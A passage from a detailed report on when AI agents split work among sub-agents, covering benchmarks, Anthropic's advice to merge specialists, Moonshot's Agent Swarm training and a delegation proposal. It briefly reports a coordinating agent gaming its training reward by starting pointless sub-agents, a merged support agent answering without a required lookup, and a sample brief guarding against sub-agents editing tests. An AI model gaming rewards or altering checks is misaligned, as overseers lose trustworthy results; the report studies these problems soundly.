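| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 65.9 |
| GoA | 67.5 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 52.7 |
| SAIGE | 75.5 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 71.8 |

On the tightly linked benchmarks, all three existing methods did worse than the single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. The Terminal Bench percentages are consistent with 249 attempts per method (83 tasks tried three times each), so SAIGE succeeded on three fewer attempts than the single agent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference between two methods would be about four points. That would make the single agent's 9.2-point lead over GoA fairly convincing, but its 5.2-point lead over TDAG could be due to chance.

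On the loosely linked benchmarks, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and SAIGE all beat the single agent. GoA did not, even though the rule favours several agents there. GoA normally combines different models, but Yuan and colleagues changed it so that every agent ran the same model in a different role, which may have removed much of its advantage.

The next table gives the tokens each method used, in millions, with input before output.

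| Method | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo | Deep Research Bench II | AgentIF-OneDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 475 / 8 | 1,408 / 10 | 2,805 / 7 | 189 / 2 |
| Three existing methods | 533–621 / 12–16 | 1,380–1,562 / 14–15 | 3,240–3,895 / 21–23 | 218–233 / 3–4 |
| SAIGE | 501 / 10 | 1,282 / 11 | 2,745 / 20 | 185 / 3 |

SAIGE saved about 2% of input tokens on each of the loosely linked benchmarks and 9% on NL2Repo, which is tightly linked. The cost formula predicts the largest savings on the loosely linked benchmarks, so it may not describe these tasks well. On Deep Research Bench II, SAIGE read 60 million fewer tokens than the single agent but wrote 13 million more, so it costs more there if the price of an output token is more than about 4.6 times that of an input token. Any discount for cached input lowers that threshold.

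The 18-point gain on AgentIF-OneDay thus came with almost no change in the amount of text, so it must come from something the formula doesn't measure. This also makes the comparison close to an equal-budget one, in which several agents clearly did better. Yuan and colleagues chose benchmarks with long tasks, which may explain why their result differs from the equal-budget experiments in which a single agent mostly did better.

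Yuan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the runs that scored well below average to find out why they failed. On the loosely linked benchmarks, single agents more often stopped before the work was complete. On the tightly linked ones, groups deadlocked more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also done the work it was diagnosing, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether a simpler remedy would keep a single agent going. In Lyu and colleagues' coding experiment, though, an instruction to check every feature before finishing recovered much of the gain from sub-agents.

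The evidence that dependencies explain the results is also thin. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the two types with one run from Terminal Bench and one from AgentIF-OneDay. They base the dependencies on a judgement of whether later work would fail without each step. The two pairs of benchmarks also differ in subject and in how they are scored, with tests for the first pair and lists of criteria for the second. A stronger experiment would vary the number of dependencies between parts of otherwise similar tasks.

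### More agents and deeper delegation

Yuan and colleagues then allowed SAIGE more agents, and allowed sub-agents to start sub-agents. These are the scores on AgentIF-OneDay:

| Most agents allowed | One level of delegation | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 56.8 |

The original setting scored highest, and even the lowest-scoring setting beat the single agent's 53.6. On Deep Research Bench II the scores fell less steeply, from 55.2 to 49.1 in the opposite corner of the table, which is below the single agent's 51.5. Some of these scores vary by a point or two with no clear pattern, so SAIGE's 0.8-point lead over TDAG on that benchmark means little.

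Since performance was best with the fewest agents tested, two or three might do better still. The experiment doesn't cover those settings.

The token counts suggest that SAIGE may not delegate only at true bridges. If it did, raising the limit from four agents to six should have little effect on tasks with few bridges. But with one level of delegation, input tokens rose 1.9-fold on AgentIF-OneDay and 2.3-fold on Deep Research Bench II, while both scores fell. The model may be starting sub-agents because it is allowed to, and finding a plausible reason for each one.

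Looking up results on demand seems to help. With four agents, disabling it lowered the score from 71.8 to 66.2 on AgentIF-OneDay and from 55.2 to 53.5 on Deep Research Bench II. But with five agents on Deep Research Bench II, the score was 0.9 points higher without it.

### Signs an agent can read before starting

An agent can't calculate a dependency graph in advance, but it can often guess the graph's shape from the request. According to a lecture at UT Austin on parallel sub-agents, a task is ready to hand over when you can name its output and the point where that output will be merged. "A list of restaurants in the old town with step-free access, to be compared with the list from the riverside" meets this test, but "Help with the venue" doesn't. The test catches vague assignments but not dependencies that nobody has thought of, like the one in the Doom task.

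The agent can also draft the brief before deciding whether to delegate. Needing to include most of the conversation so far is a sign of many dependencies between the delegated work and the rest of the task. Anthropic advises keeping a chain of steps in one session when the second step needs the full output of the first and the third needs both.

The amount of reading matters too. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* recommends isolating a subtask in a sub-agent when it produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when it is clear what to extract. In its example, a customer-support agent diagnosing a fault looks up an order history of over 2,000 tokens but needs only 50 to 100 of them, so a sub-agent would have little to pass back. Anthropic also treats ten or more files to explore, or three or more independent pieces of work,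 as a strong sign in favour of sub-agents. It gives no measurements to support these numbers, so they are best read as rules of thumb.

If more than one agent will edit the same files, that is a sign the task shouldn't be split. Anthropic recommends giving coding agents separate copies of the project when their tasks involve the same files. This doesn't remove the dependency, though, and any conflict appears when the copies are merged, as it did in Anthropic's game-building groups.

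Dividing work by type can separate the steps that depend on each other most. Anthropic warns against giving one agent the features, another the tests and a third the review, because each handoff loses context. The tests depend on many small decisions made while writing the feature, so the same agent should usually write both. Review is a partial exception, since Cognition's reviewer worked best without the writer's history.

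A later step sometimes needs the reasons for a result as well as the result. Suppose a sub-agent reports that three restaurants in the old town are suitable, and Ruth then says that Sunday would do just as well. The coordinating agent now needs to know which restaurants the sub-agent rejected only because they were full on Saturday. If the coordinating agent suspects the date might change, it can ask the sub-agent to give a reason for each rejection, which adds a few lines to the report. If almost anything might change, it is usually better for the coordinating agent to do the search itself.

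## Moving specialist sub-agents back into one agent

The steps of a customer conversation depend heavily on each other, yet many companies have split these conversations among a dozen sub-agents. In October 2026 Anthropic advised its business customers to undo much of this splitting. Its *Building agents* (2026) explains when to merge sub-agents back into the main agent, drawing on systems that large organisations run on Anthropic's platform.

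### A design that copies the organisation chart

Suppose a customer of a clothing shop writes that her new jacket is too small and asks whether a larger one could arrive by Friday. In the design Anthropic criticises, a router sorts the message by topic, a planner breaks the request into steps, and a coordinating agent passes the steps to specialists for returns, stock and shipping. The returns specialist needs her order history, the stock specialist needs the size and colour, and the shipping specialist needs her address and the deadline, so the coordinating agent writes three briefs from one short conversation.

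Companies end up with this design because a different team owns each department's software. Each team builds its own agent, and a central team later adds a coordinating agent. Anthropic calls this a copy of the organisation chart and an example of Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that mirror their own structure. The teams can release their agents without waiting for each other, but the customer's request crosses the boundaries between the teams.

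Anthropic's *Building agents* lists five problems that follow:

- Details go missing as agents pass work back and forth.
- The company ends up with hundreds of overlapping sub-agents that nobody in particular owns.
- Every team adds a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness sends with each request) until the rules contradict each other.
- Each team tests its own subtask, and nobody tests the whole.
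- Customers wait longer.

One company found that its dozen specialists made it hard to keep a consistent tone and slowed the replies.

Only the lost details and the waiting come directly from splitting up the conversation. The other problems come from many teams working without a common owner, and moving to a single agent doesn't fix them. The teams could easily replace hundreds of overlapping sub-agents with hundreds of overlapping skills.

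### What replaces the specialists

In the replacement, one agent holds the whole conversation and takes over each part of the old design.

| Old part | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Router and planner | The agent reads the request and plans for itself |
| A specialist's instructions | A skill |
| A specialist's actions, such as issuing a refund | A tool |
| Rules that apply to every conversation | The system prompt |

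The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and tool, and the harness loads the full text when the agent asks for it. An agent that loads the returns skill has already read the customer's message, so nobody has to brief a sub-agent. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes the same design for Anthropic's shopping agents and reports that a handoff to a sub-agent can use several times the tokens and adds seconds of waiting.

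Loading a skill also costs money, because it takes an extra call to the model. Shazal and Koen suggest putting instructions in the system prompt if at least a third of the traffic needs them, and in a skill otherwise. A rough calculation with invented sizes gives a similar figure. They say rereading cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, and storing it costs about 1.25 times the normal price. Suppose the returns instructions are 2,000 tokens long and a conversation takes ten calls. Keeping them in the system prompt adds the price of 10 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 normal input tokens to every conversation.

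As a skill, the instructions cost almost nothing until a customer needs them. Loading them then takes an extra call that rereads the history, which costs 2,000 if the history is 20,000 tokens long. Storing the skill costs 2,500 and rereading it in five later calls costs 1,000, so the total is 5,500. Keeping the instructions in the system prompt costs 2,000 in every conversation, so it is cheaper when more than 2,000/5,500, or about 36%, of conversations need them. If the history is only 5,000 tokens long, the threshold rises to 50%. The calculation leaves out the extra time the customer waits for the skill to load, which is another reason to favour the system prompt.

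Some instructions belong in the system prompt even if they are rarely needed. Shazal and Koen's examples are safety and legal rules, and facts about the user such as allergies. An agent booking Ruth's lunch shouldn't have to load a skill to find out that two guests have nut allergies.

### Migrating one sub-agent at a time

*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the October advice, describes the steps of a migration. The company first collects about ten example tasks with known good results and measures how well the existing system does on them. A central team maintains the tests of whole conversations, while each department keeps a smaller set of tests for its own skill.

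The company then picks the most closely linked sub-agents, which wait for each other's results, use the same data or often run together. In the clothing shop, returns and stock would probably come first. Before rewriting anything, the developers let the main agent call the existing sub-agents as tools, so that it keeps the conversation and receives only their results. This gives them a baseline.

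Next they move one sub-agent into the single agent, turning its instructions into a skill and its calls to company software into tools. Anthropic recommends grouping tools by what the user is trying to do. For example, one tool might report whether a larger jacket can arrive by Friday, where the old specialists would have checked stock and delivery times separately. Then they run each example several times again and check which tasks went from success to failure, as well as the total score. Because they moved only one sub-agent, they can tell which change caused any new failures.

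In one case a support agent became faster after the merger, but it answered a question about a delivery date without looking the date up with the shipping specialist, as it should have. In the old design, the lookup probably happened because the router sent every delivery question to that specialist. After the merger, the lookup depended on the agent's judgement. A sensible first fix would be a rule in the system prompt that forbids giving a delivery date without calling the shipping tool.

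Cornelißen also mentions a regression that appeared in only one of two runs. If a fault appears in half of all runs, a single run misses it half the time, and five runs miss it about 3% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with situations that the examples leave out. If a merger breaks a kind of request that makes up 5% of the traffic, ten random examples will include no such request about 60% of the time. Ten examples are enough to start with, but a company with many thousands of customers needs more before it switches off the old system.

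### What the customer comparisons show

Anthropic reports that, in comparisons across several business deployments, one agent with skills frequently produced better results than sub-agents or a single agent with every instruction in one long prompt. It also often cost less and took less time per task. One customer found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

That is the only figure Anthropic gives for the comparison. It doesn't name the customers or specify how many "several" is. Shazal and Koen wrote in September that the single agent "consistently" did better. The October article links to the same comparison but uses "frequently" instead, which suggests that sub-agents did better at least sometimes.

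*Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet*, an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, cites Anthropic's own figures that shopping carts are up to 35% larger with its agents and that shoppers are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. These figures describe what happens when a shop adopts an agent, so they can't show whether a group of agents would have sold less.

Anthropic sells the platform, and the article promotes the company's migration kit. However, Anthropic bills by the token, and the advice should lower the bill for each task. It also has products that depend on many agents. The Chinese technology news site 智东西 (2026), in *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent*, points out that the company had spent the preceding months promoting teams of agents with Claude Opus 4.6 and multi-agent workflows with Opus 4.8.

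Some outside evidence supports the move back to a single agent. Cornelißen mentions tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, in which teams of agents were hardly more accurate than single agents and much more expensive. Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment is closer to these deployments, and a single agent also did better than a group there. Their group was badly built in some respects, but some of the systems that companies are now dismantling presumably are too.

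### How the advice changed during 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic had already advised developers to start with one agent, because several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. The ratios measured in the experiments on coding and reasoning are mostly near the bottom of that range or below it. Anthropic had also seen teams spend months building multi-agent systems and then find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

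The January guide listed three conditions in which several agents did better: irrelevant material in the context was lowering quality, parts of the task could run in parallel, or specialisation helped an agent choose tools or stay focused. The October list is nearly the same, reserving sub-agents for cases where a full context measurably hurts performance, where parallel tasks benefit from fresh contexts that the harness can throw away, or where a single agent chooses the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions.

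Developers can now give a single agent more tools before they need to split it up. In January, Anthropic said trouble starts at about 15 to 20 tools. In one of its examples, an agent had more than 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging, and the solution was to divide them among three specialists. By October, according to Cornelißen, the limit was 30 to 50 tool definitions in the prompt, and the usual remedy was tool search, which loads a definition only when the agent looks for it. Anthropic had already recommended in January that developers try tool search before splitting up an agent, and said it could cut token use by up to 85%. With tool search, an agent can have hundreds of tools available and only a few in its context.

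The January guide gives no error rates for its threshold, so a company should test its own agent by adding tools until the agent starts to pick the wrong ones. How similar the tools are probably matters more than how many there are. An agent with only three tools may choose badly if they are "cancel an order", "cancel a delivery" and "cancel a return".

Conflicting instructions can be a reason to keep a sub-agent, but Anthropic also lists them among the problems caused by the old design. If the returns team promises refunds within 30 days and the sales team promises 14, separate agents will each follow their own team's rule and give the customer two answers. It is better for the teams to agree on one rule. Separate agents make more sense when the instructions suit different jobs, such as being patient with customers and being strict when reviewing code.

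### Which sub-agents to keep

Research remains a good reason to use sub-agents, and Anthropic still cites its own research system as an example. Independent checking is another.

Separate permissions are harder to replace. A skill is text, so loading it tells an agent what to do but doesn't stop it from doing anything else. Anthropic gives the example of a document-reviewing sub-agent that can only read and search files, so it can't alter them by accident. When a company merges its specialists, the agent that reads customers' messages may also be able to issue refunds, so the harness has to enforce the limits. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* explains that in the merchant version of its shopping system, a person approves any change the agent suggests on its own initiative before it goes live.

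Shazal and Koen also make an exception for a department that already has its own purpose-built agent, such as a pharmacy with its own legal obligations. They recommend giving that agent the whole conversation until the task is finished, so that the customer talks to it directly rather than through a coordinating agent.

If a company keeps sub-agents, it also has to stop the main agent from using them too often, which was a problem in Anthropic's early research system and in one mode of Claude Code. *Subagents*, the database company ClickHouse's documentation for its own agent builder, advises developers to avoid sub-agents for trivial calls. ClickHouse also sets hard limits, which include ten listed sub-agents per agent and five levels of delegation. A single agent can't delegate too much, but it can fail to look up something a specialist would have checked, as the question about the delivery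 date showed.

### How much of the shift comes from stronger models

Anthropic attributes much of this change to better models. It tells customers that most of their routers and planners were doing work "the model no longer needed done for it", and says the improvement began with Claude Opus 4.5. It has also cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, partly by moving material into skills and tools that load on demand.

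Some developers describe the same change. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026) describes how one developer chained together several fragile sub-agents in 2024 to make up for gaps in what models could do, then moved to a simpler arrangement in 2025. By January 2026, the developer found a general-purpose harness good enough for 90% of uses. *Building an internal agent* describes how another developer often thought sub-agents were necessary, then found an alternative "that felt more natural". These are individual accounts, and people whose sub-agents worked well may have had less reason to write about them.

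Nobody in these sources compared the old and new designs with both an older and a newer model, which would be the decisive test. Skills and tool search came into use while the models were improving, so either could explain the gains. The developers who replaced their routers may also have written better instructions the second time.

The argument against splitting a closely linked conversation among agents applies to weak models as well as strong ones, and Yan made it about coding in June 2025. A returns agent's summary for a shipping agent could leave out the Friday deadline in 2024 just as it could in 2026. Stronger models probably removed the main obstacle to using one agent instead, because it can now handle a longer history and more tools without losing track. That explains why Anthropic's advice changed most for customer conversations and least for research, where the parts were already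 independent.

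## Training a model to decide when to delegate

People wrote most of the delegation policies so far, such as Anthropic's table matching the number of sub-agents to the type of question and the rule behind SAIGE. A developer can instead train the model to decide for itself when to delegate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

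The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this method for Agent Swarm, a mode of its Kimi K2.5 model in which a coordinating agent can start many sub-agents at once. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains the training.

### How Moonshot trained the coordinating agent

Moonshot trained only the coordinating agent and ran the sub-agents on fixed, earlier versions of the model. A team can get the right answer even though one sub-agent made a mistake, or fail even though most of them did good work, so the final score doesn't show which agent should change. Training them all together would also be unstable, since the coordinating agent would be learning to direct sub-agents that kept changing. When the sub-agents are fixed, the coordinating agent can treat their reports like the results of any other tool.

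The reward for each attempt has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(result)

The first part rewards the coordinating agent for starting sub-agents, the second depends on how many of them finish their assignments, and the last scores the final answer. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the first two parts count.

Moonshot added the first part because the coordinating agent otherwise tended to end up doing everything itself, which the company calls serial collapse. A plausible reason is that an untrained agent writes poor briefs, so its first delegations score badly and it stops delegating before it learns to do it well. But a reward for starting sub-agents encourages the agent to start many of them without really dividing the work. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, and added the second part to prevent it. It reduced both weights to zero during training,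 so that by the end only the result counted.

The finish rate is a weak safeguard, because a sub-agent can easily finish a pointless assignment. And once the weights reach zero, nothing in this formula penalises a sub-agent that wasn't needed. Moonshot does limit the number of steps, but it counts them in an unusual way:

critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps in stage *t* + steps of the slowest sub-agent in stage *t*)

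Suppose Ruth's agent takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then one step to choose a restaurant. The agents take 54 steps in total, but only 32 are critical. If the coordinating agent splits the longest search into two searches of 15 steps, the total is still 54 but the critical steps fall to 17. Counting critical steps is a sensible way to measure time, and training on that count teaches the agent to divide work evenly. But Ruth's agent could then start twenty more sub-agents of 15 steps each without adding any critical steps, even though they would add 300 steps to the total and raise the bill. Moonshot also rewards its models for saving tokens in other training, but doesn't say whether that reward counts the tokens sub-agents use.

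Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts didn't tell the model to delegate. Accuracy and the number of sub-agents running in parallel both rose during training. But because the tasks favoured delegation, the model had little opportunity to learn when to work alone. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, offers Agent Swarm as a separate mode, so the user still decides whether a task needs a swarm.

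### What the swarm gained

Moonshot used WideSearch and an in-house test to compare Agent Swarm with the same model working alone. In WideSearch, agents fill in tables with facts from many web pages, and the score accounts for both wrong and missing entries. Moonshot designed the in-house test to reward splitting up the work.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Agent Swarm |
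|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | Not tested | 79.0 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | Not tested | 58.3 |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp disappears when the single agent gets a simple way to manage its context. In the first column, the agent failed any question that overflowed its context window of 256,000 tokens. In the second, the harness deleted the agent's history whenever it grew too long, so it could continue. The swarm beat this second version by only 3.5 points. If Moonshot ran all 1,266 questions once with the single agent and once with the swarm, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the remaining gain is probably real but modest.

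The budgets weren't equal either. On BrowseComp, the coordinating agent could take 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take 100, so a swarm with ten sub-agents could take over a thousand in total.

The gain in speed is larger. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. The announcement on Kimi gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps that translates into time, so Moonshot may have estimated some of the saving from step counts.

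Moonshot doesn't report how the coordinating agent performed in the same harness before its training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning to delegate and how much from having sub-agents.

### Learning from recorded examples

SearchSwarm, the web research system by Lan and colleagues, does include a comparison of this kind. The skill they want to teach, which they call "delegation intelligence", includes judging when to delegate, how to scope each subtask, what context the sub-agent needs, and how to integrate the results.

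The researchers taught a small model, Tongyi DeepResearch, to delegate through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples. To produce the examples, they wrote detailed instructions for delegating and had other models follow them while answering research questions. In some runs, one model acted as both coordinator and helper. In others, a stronger model directed a weaker one, on the theory that unreliable helpers force the coordinator to divide the work more carefully and check it more strictly. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer, and removed those with faults such as invented citations or repeated identical searches. They then trained Tongyi DeepResearch to reproduce what the agents had written in the remaining runs.

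| Model and setting | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, working alone | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| After training, working alone | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| After training, with sub-agents | 68.1 | 73.3 |

The 52.0 comes from a sample of 200 questions, on which the untrained model scored 43.5. Before training, the model never called a sub-agent, even with the detailed instructions. The instructions did help the larger DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 47.7 on the same questions when working alone, 50.0 with a bare tool for starting sub-agents, and 57.7 with the full instructions. Training may therefore matter most for small models, or for models like Tongyi DeepResearch that were previously trained to search alone.

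About a third of the improvement on BrowseComp remained when the trained model had no sub-agents, which suggests that it had also become better at research in general. The rest could come from good delegation or from the extra context that sub-agents provide. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context differently, scored 67.9 on BrowseComp and 72.3 on the Chinese version, almost as high as SearchSwarm. As with Kimi K2.5, delegating did only slightly better than another good way of managing context.

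The filter also doesn't check whether delegating was necessary. If an agent used four sub-agents to correctly answer a question it could have answered alone, its run stays in the training data. The instructions also encouraged delegation, so the model probably learned more about how to delegate than about when not to. The trained coordinating agent did adapt to the task: over 70% of its tool calls were to sub-agents on BrowseComp, compared with between 43% and 51% on GAIA's assistant tasks and another search benchmark. It often used its own tools to open pages that sub-agents had cited, presumably to check them.

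### How well models delegate in someone else's harness

Moonshot tested its models in a harness it had built for them, as did Lan and colleagues. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests ten models in the same harness. It has eight types of task with 50 examples each, including mathematics, downloading the right files from a cluttered website, finding the cause of a software failure, and writing a long survey article.

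In SwarmBench, the coordinating agent can't use tools or answer the question itself, and the harness hides part of the task from it. It has to create sub-agents and choose one of six cheaper models for each, using short descriptions of the models' strengths. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model delegates, but not how well it decides when to delegate.

The table shows six of the ten models. The average covers all eight tasks, and every score is out of 100.

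| Coordinating model | Average | File download | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 40.6 | 67.1 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.4 | 79.5 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 25.2 | 21.7 | 11.3 |

Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten models, although Moonshot had trained it specifically to coordinate sub-agents, including on wide searches and bulk downloads. The web search task uses questions from WideSearch, where Kimi K2.5 scored 79.0 in Moonshot's harness. Much of the drop comes from the weaker helpers and the hidden context, since even GPT-5.4 scored only 38.7. But most of the other models did much better than Kimi under the same restrictions, so its learned policy doesn't seem to transfer well. This is probably because Moonshot trained it to direct models from its own family, which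 gave it no practice in choosing between unfamiliar ones. It came second on two tasks that depend on assigning roles, though no model scored above about 10 on either.

Kimi K2.5 also ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. The later Kimi K3 showed a similar tendency with its large batches of sub-agents in Kimi Code.

To find out where the coordination goes wrong, Gao and colleagues had another model read each run and separately score how well the coordinating agent divided the task, assigned the work and combined the results. For assigning work, the judge model checks whether each sub-agent has a specific role that doesn't overlap with the others, whether the chosen model suits the job, and whether the brief sets a concrete, limited task. For combining results, it checks whether the coordinating agent waits for the reports that matter, compares them,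 and uses the evidence to settle disagreements. The scores agreed fairly well with a human's (correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8).

Combining results was the weakest skill overall. The judge's instructions list typical mistakes, such as giving a sub-agent a vague role like "help me think", never sending it a clear task, trusting one report despite conflicting evidence, or waiting for reports and then ignoring them. Gao and colleagues don't count how often each mistake occurred.

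A single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent also got the same budget as a swarm that Haiku coordinated, and could keep revising its answer. On long-form writing, the extra money raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm scored higher on three of the four tasks in this comparison. It could also use several models, so its advantage may not come from dividing the work.

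### Does training replace written rules?

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, predicted this kind of training before Moonshot published its method. In its *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Ho and Denain argued that multi-agent systems will spread because parallel work saves so much time, and that developers can't specify in advance how many sub-agents every task will need or how the agents should avoid interfering with each other. They expected training to make elaborate prompts unnecessary, just as better training had removed the need to tell a model to think step by step. They thought major announcements of models trained to coordinate might come within a year or two.

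Moonshot's came less than six months later. The SearchSwarm result also supports the argument, since a small model that ignored written instructions began to delegate after training. But Moonshot's harness still has a hand-written limit on how many steps each agent may take, and its prompt still describes the sub-agents and how the coordinating agent should use them.

Epoch AI also expected most economically important tasks to split into parts that need little shared context, though it said the share of such tasks was an open problem. Later evidence is less encouraging. Anthropic advised its customers to drop their fixed routers and specialists, as the forecast would suggest, but the replacement was usually a single agent rather than a team that had learned to coordinate.

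Another objection is that a learned decision is harder to inspect than a rule. A developer can change a written rule that allows ten sub-agents for a simple comparison, but if a trained model starts ten, the developer has to infer the habit from many runs, and removing it may take more training. A hard limit in the harness can cap the number of sub-agents, but it doesn't improve the model's judgement about how many to use.

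Gao and colleagues had a model read records of earlier runs and write advice for the coordinating agent, including general workflows, small tips and notes on how well each helper model had performed. People can read and edit this advice, and the coordinating agent doesn't need retraining. With the advice, GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher on finding the causes of software failures and 6.5 higher on long-form writing, but only 0.3 higher on questions about long documents. The same advice helped four other models in 14 of 16 cases. The advice came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with its tasks.

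The advice doesn't always carry over to other kinds of task. On web search, Haiku scored 19.1 without advice, 23.6 with advice drawn from web searches, and between 11.4 and 18.5 with advice drawn from other tasks. Written advice can therefore be as narrow as a trained policy, but a developer can see which task it came from and remove it.

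## Agreeing how work will be checked before handing it over

Moonshot's training rewarded the coordinating agent when sub-agents finished their assignments, but a sub-agent can finish without doing anything useful. Someone first has to decide what counts as a finished assignment and how to check it. Tomašev and colleagues built their February 2026 Google DeepMind proposal around that requirement.

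### The Google DeepMind proposal

They define intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, makes roles and intent clear, and gives the two parties grounds for trusting each other. Assigning the work is therefore only part of delegating it. When Ruth's agent asks a sub-agent to book a restaurant, it also has to settle whether the sub-agent may spend Ruth's money and who is responsible for a bad booking.

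The proposal lists eleven properties of a task that should guide the decision. Six of them correspond closely to the quantities in the formula for comparing choices.

| Property | What the delegator needs to know | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | How hard and expensive it is to check the result | How many errors a check catches, and its cost |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effects | The loss *L* |
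| Criticality | How serious a failure would be | The loss *L* |
| Cost | What the tokens, fees and energy come to | The cost *C* |
| Uncertainty | How unclear the inputs or the chances of success are | The chance *p* |
| Subjectivity | Whether success is a matter of fact or of preference | Who is able to check |

The other five properties are complexity, duration, the resources required, legal and other constraints, and the amount and sensitivity of the background information the work needs. The proposal doesn't weight the properties, so a developer learns which facts to gather but not what to do when the properties conflict. Under the proposal, short, low-stakes tasks with a predictable outcome can skip the procedure.

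Its central rule is "contract-first decomposition", which means an agent may hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a formal proof or a unit test (a small program that tests one piece of code). For example, an agent could hand over "return the correct refund for any cancellation time" but not "improve the booking site".

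Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a handshake before the work starts. The delegator names the evidence it will require, such as a test log, and the agent that will check it. A delegate that can't produce the evidence has to decline, so both learn of the problem before either has done much work.

The paper proposes this design but reports no experiments. Much of the design, including competitive bids, payments held in escrow and signed certificates, is meant for markets where agents with different owners trade. A coordinating agent that starts its own sub-agents needs few of these features, but it can still use the verification rule.

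### Responsibility along a chain of agents

Suppose Ruth's agent asks a travel company's agent to arrange hotel rooms for the guests, and the travel agent passes part of the work to a hotel chain's agent. Under the proposal, the travel agent must verify the hotel agent's work. Ruth's agent then checks the travel agent's own work and confirms that the travel agent did this verification. If the hotel agent books the wrong dates, Ruth's agent holds the travel agent responsible, and the travel agent seeks redress from the hotel agent.

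Agents further down the chain have less authority. The travel agent gives the hotel agent only the permissions it needs, perhaps the right to reserve rooms but not to charge Ruth's card. Since Ruth can't audit every agent in a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the person to renew its authority.

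Responsibility of this kind means little inside a single harness, where a sub-agent has no money or reputation to lose and the people who run the system bear the loss. Dividing the checking still makes sense, but when Ruth's agent confirms that the travel agent did its checks, it can discover a missing check but not a careless one. The travel agent's sign-off looks the same whether it studied the bookings or only glanced at them. Ruth's agent should therefore check important points, such as the dates, in the hotel bookings itself.

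### One brief for a coding task

Suppose a coordinating agent is rebuilding a restaurant's booking site and gives a sub-agent the refund rules. Customers who cancel at least 48 hours before the meal get their whole deposit back, those who cancel at least 24 hours before get half, and later cancellations get nothing. A brief that settles the checking in advance could look like this:

| Part | Content |
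|---|---|
| Scope | Calculate the refund when a customer cancels. Leave the payment code and the cancellation page alone. |
| Files owned | `refunds.py`. Read any other file, but edit none. |
| Interface | `refund_due(booking, cancelled_at)` returns a whole number of pence. |
| Tests that must pass | Everything in `test_refunds.py`, plus the site's existing tests. |
| Budget | 150,000 tokens or 20 minutes, with a basic working version saved after 10 minutes. |
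| What to return | The identifier of the saved version, the command that runs the tests, and a list of anything unfinished or assumed. |
| On failure | After two failed attempts at the same test, stop. Return the test's output and what you tried. Do not edit the test or widen the scope. |

Several rows guard against faults that Li and colleagues found in their coding runs, such as overwritten files, mismatched interfaces and work lost at the deadline. The last row also keeps the next agent from repeating failed attempts.

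The coordinating agent writes `test_refunds.py` before handing over the work. The tests might cover a cancellation made exactly 48 hours before the meal, one made a minute later, and one made after the meal, which the function should refuse. They might also cover a weekend when the clocks change, when the same clock time two days earlier isn't 48 hours earlier. Writing these cases forces the coordinating agent to decide what the restaurant's policy means, which a sub-agent would otherwise have to guess.

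These tests can all pass while the site pays the wrong refund, because the cancellation page may never call the new function. After merging the parts, the coordinating agent therefore needs to run one more test that cancels a booking on the site and checks the refund. In Lyu and colleagues' Lua experiment, the missing code was also in a connection between parts.

The refund rules alone are small enough that the coordinating agent should probably write them itself. The same seven parts would also work for a larger task, such as everything that happens when a customer cancels.

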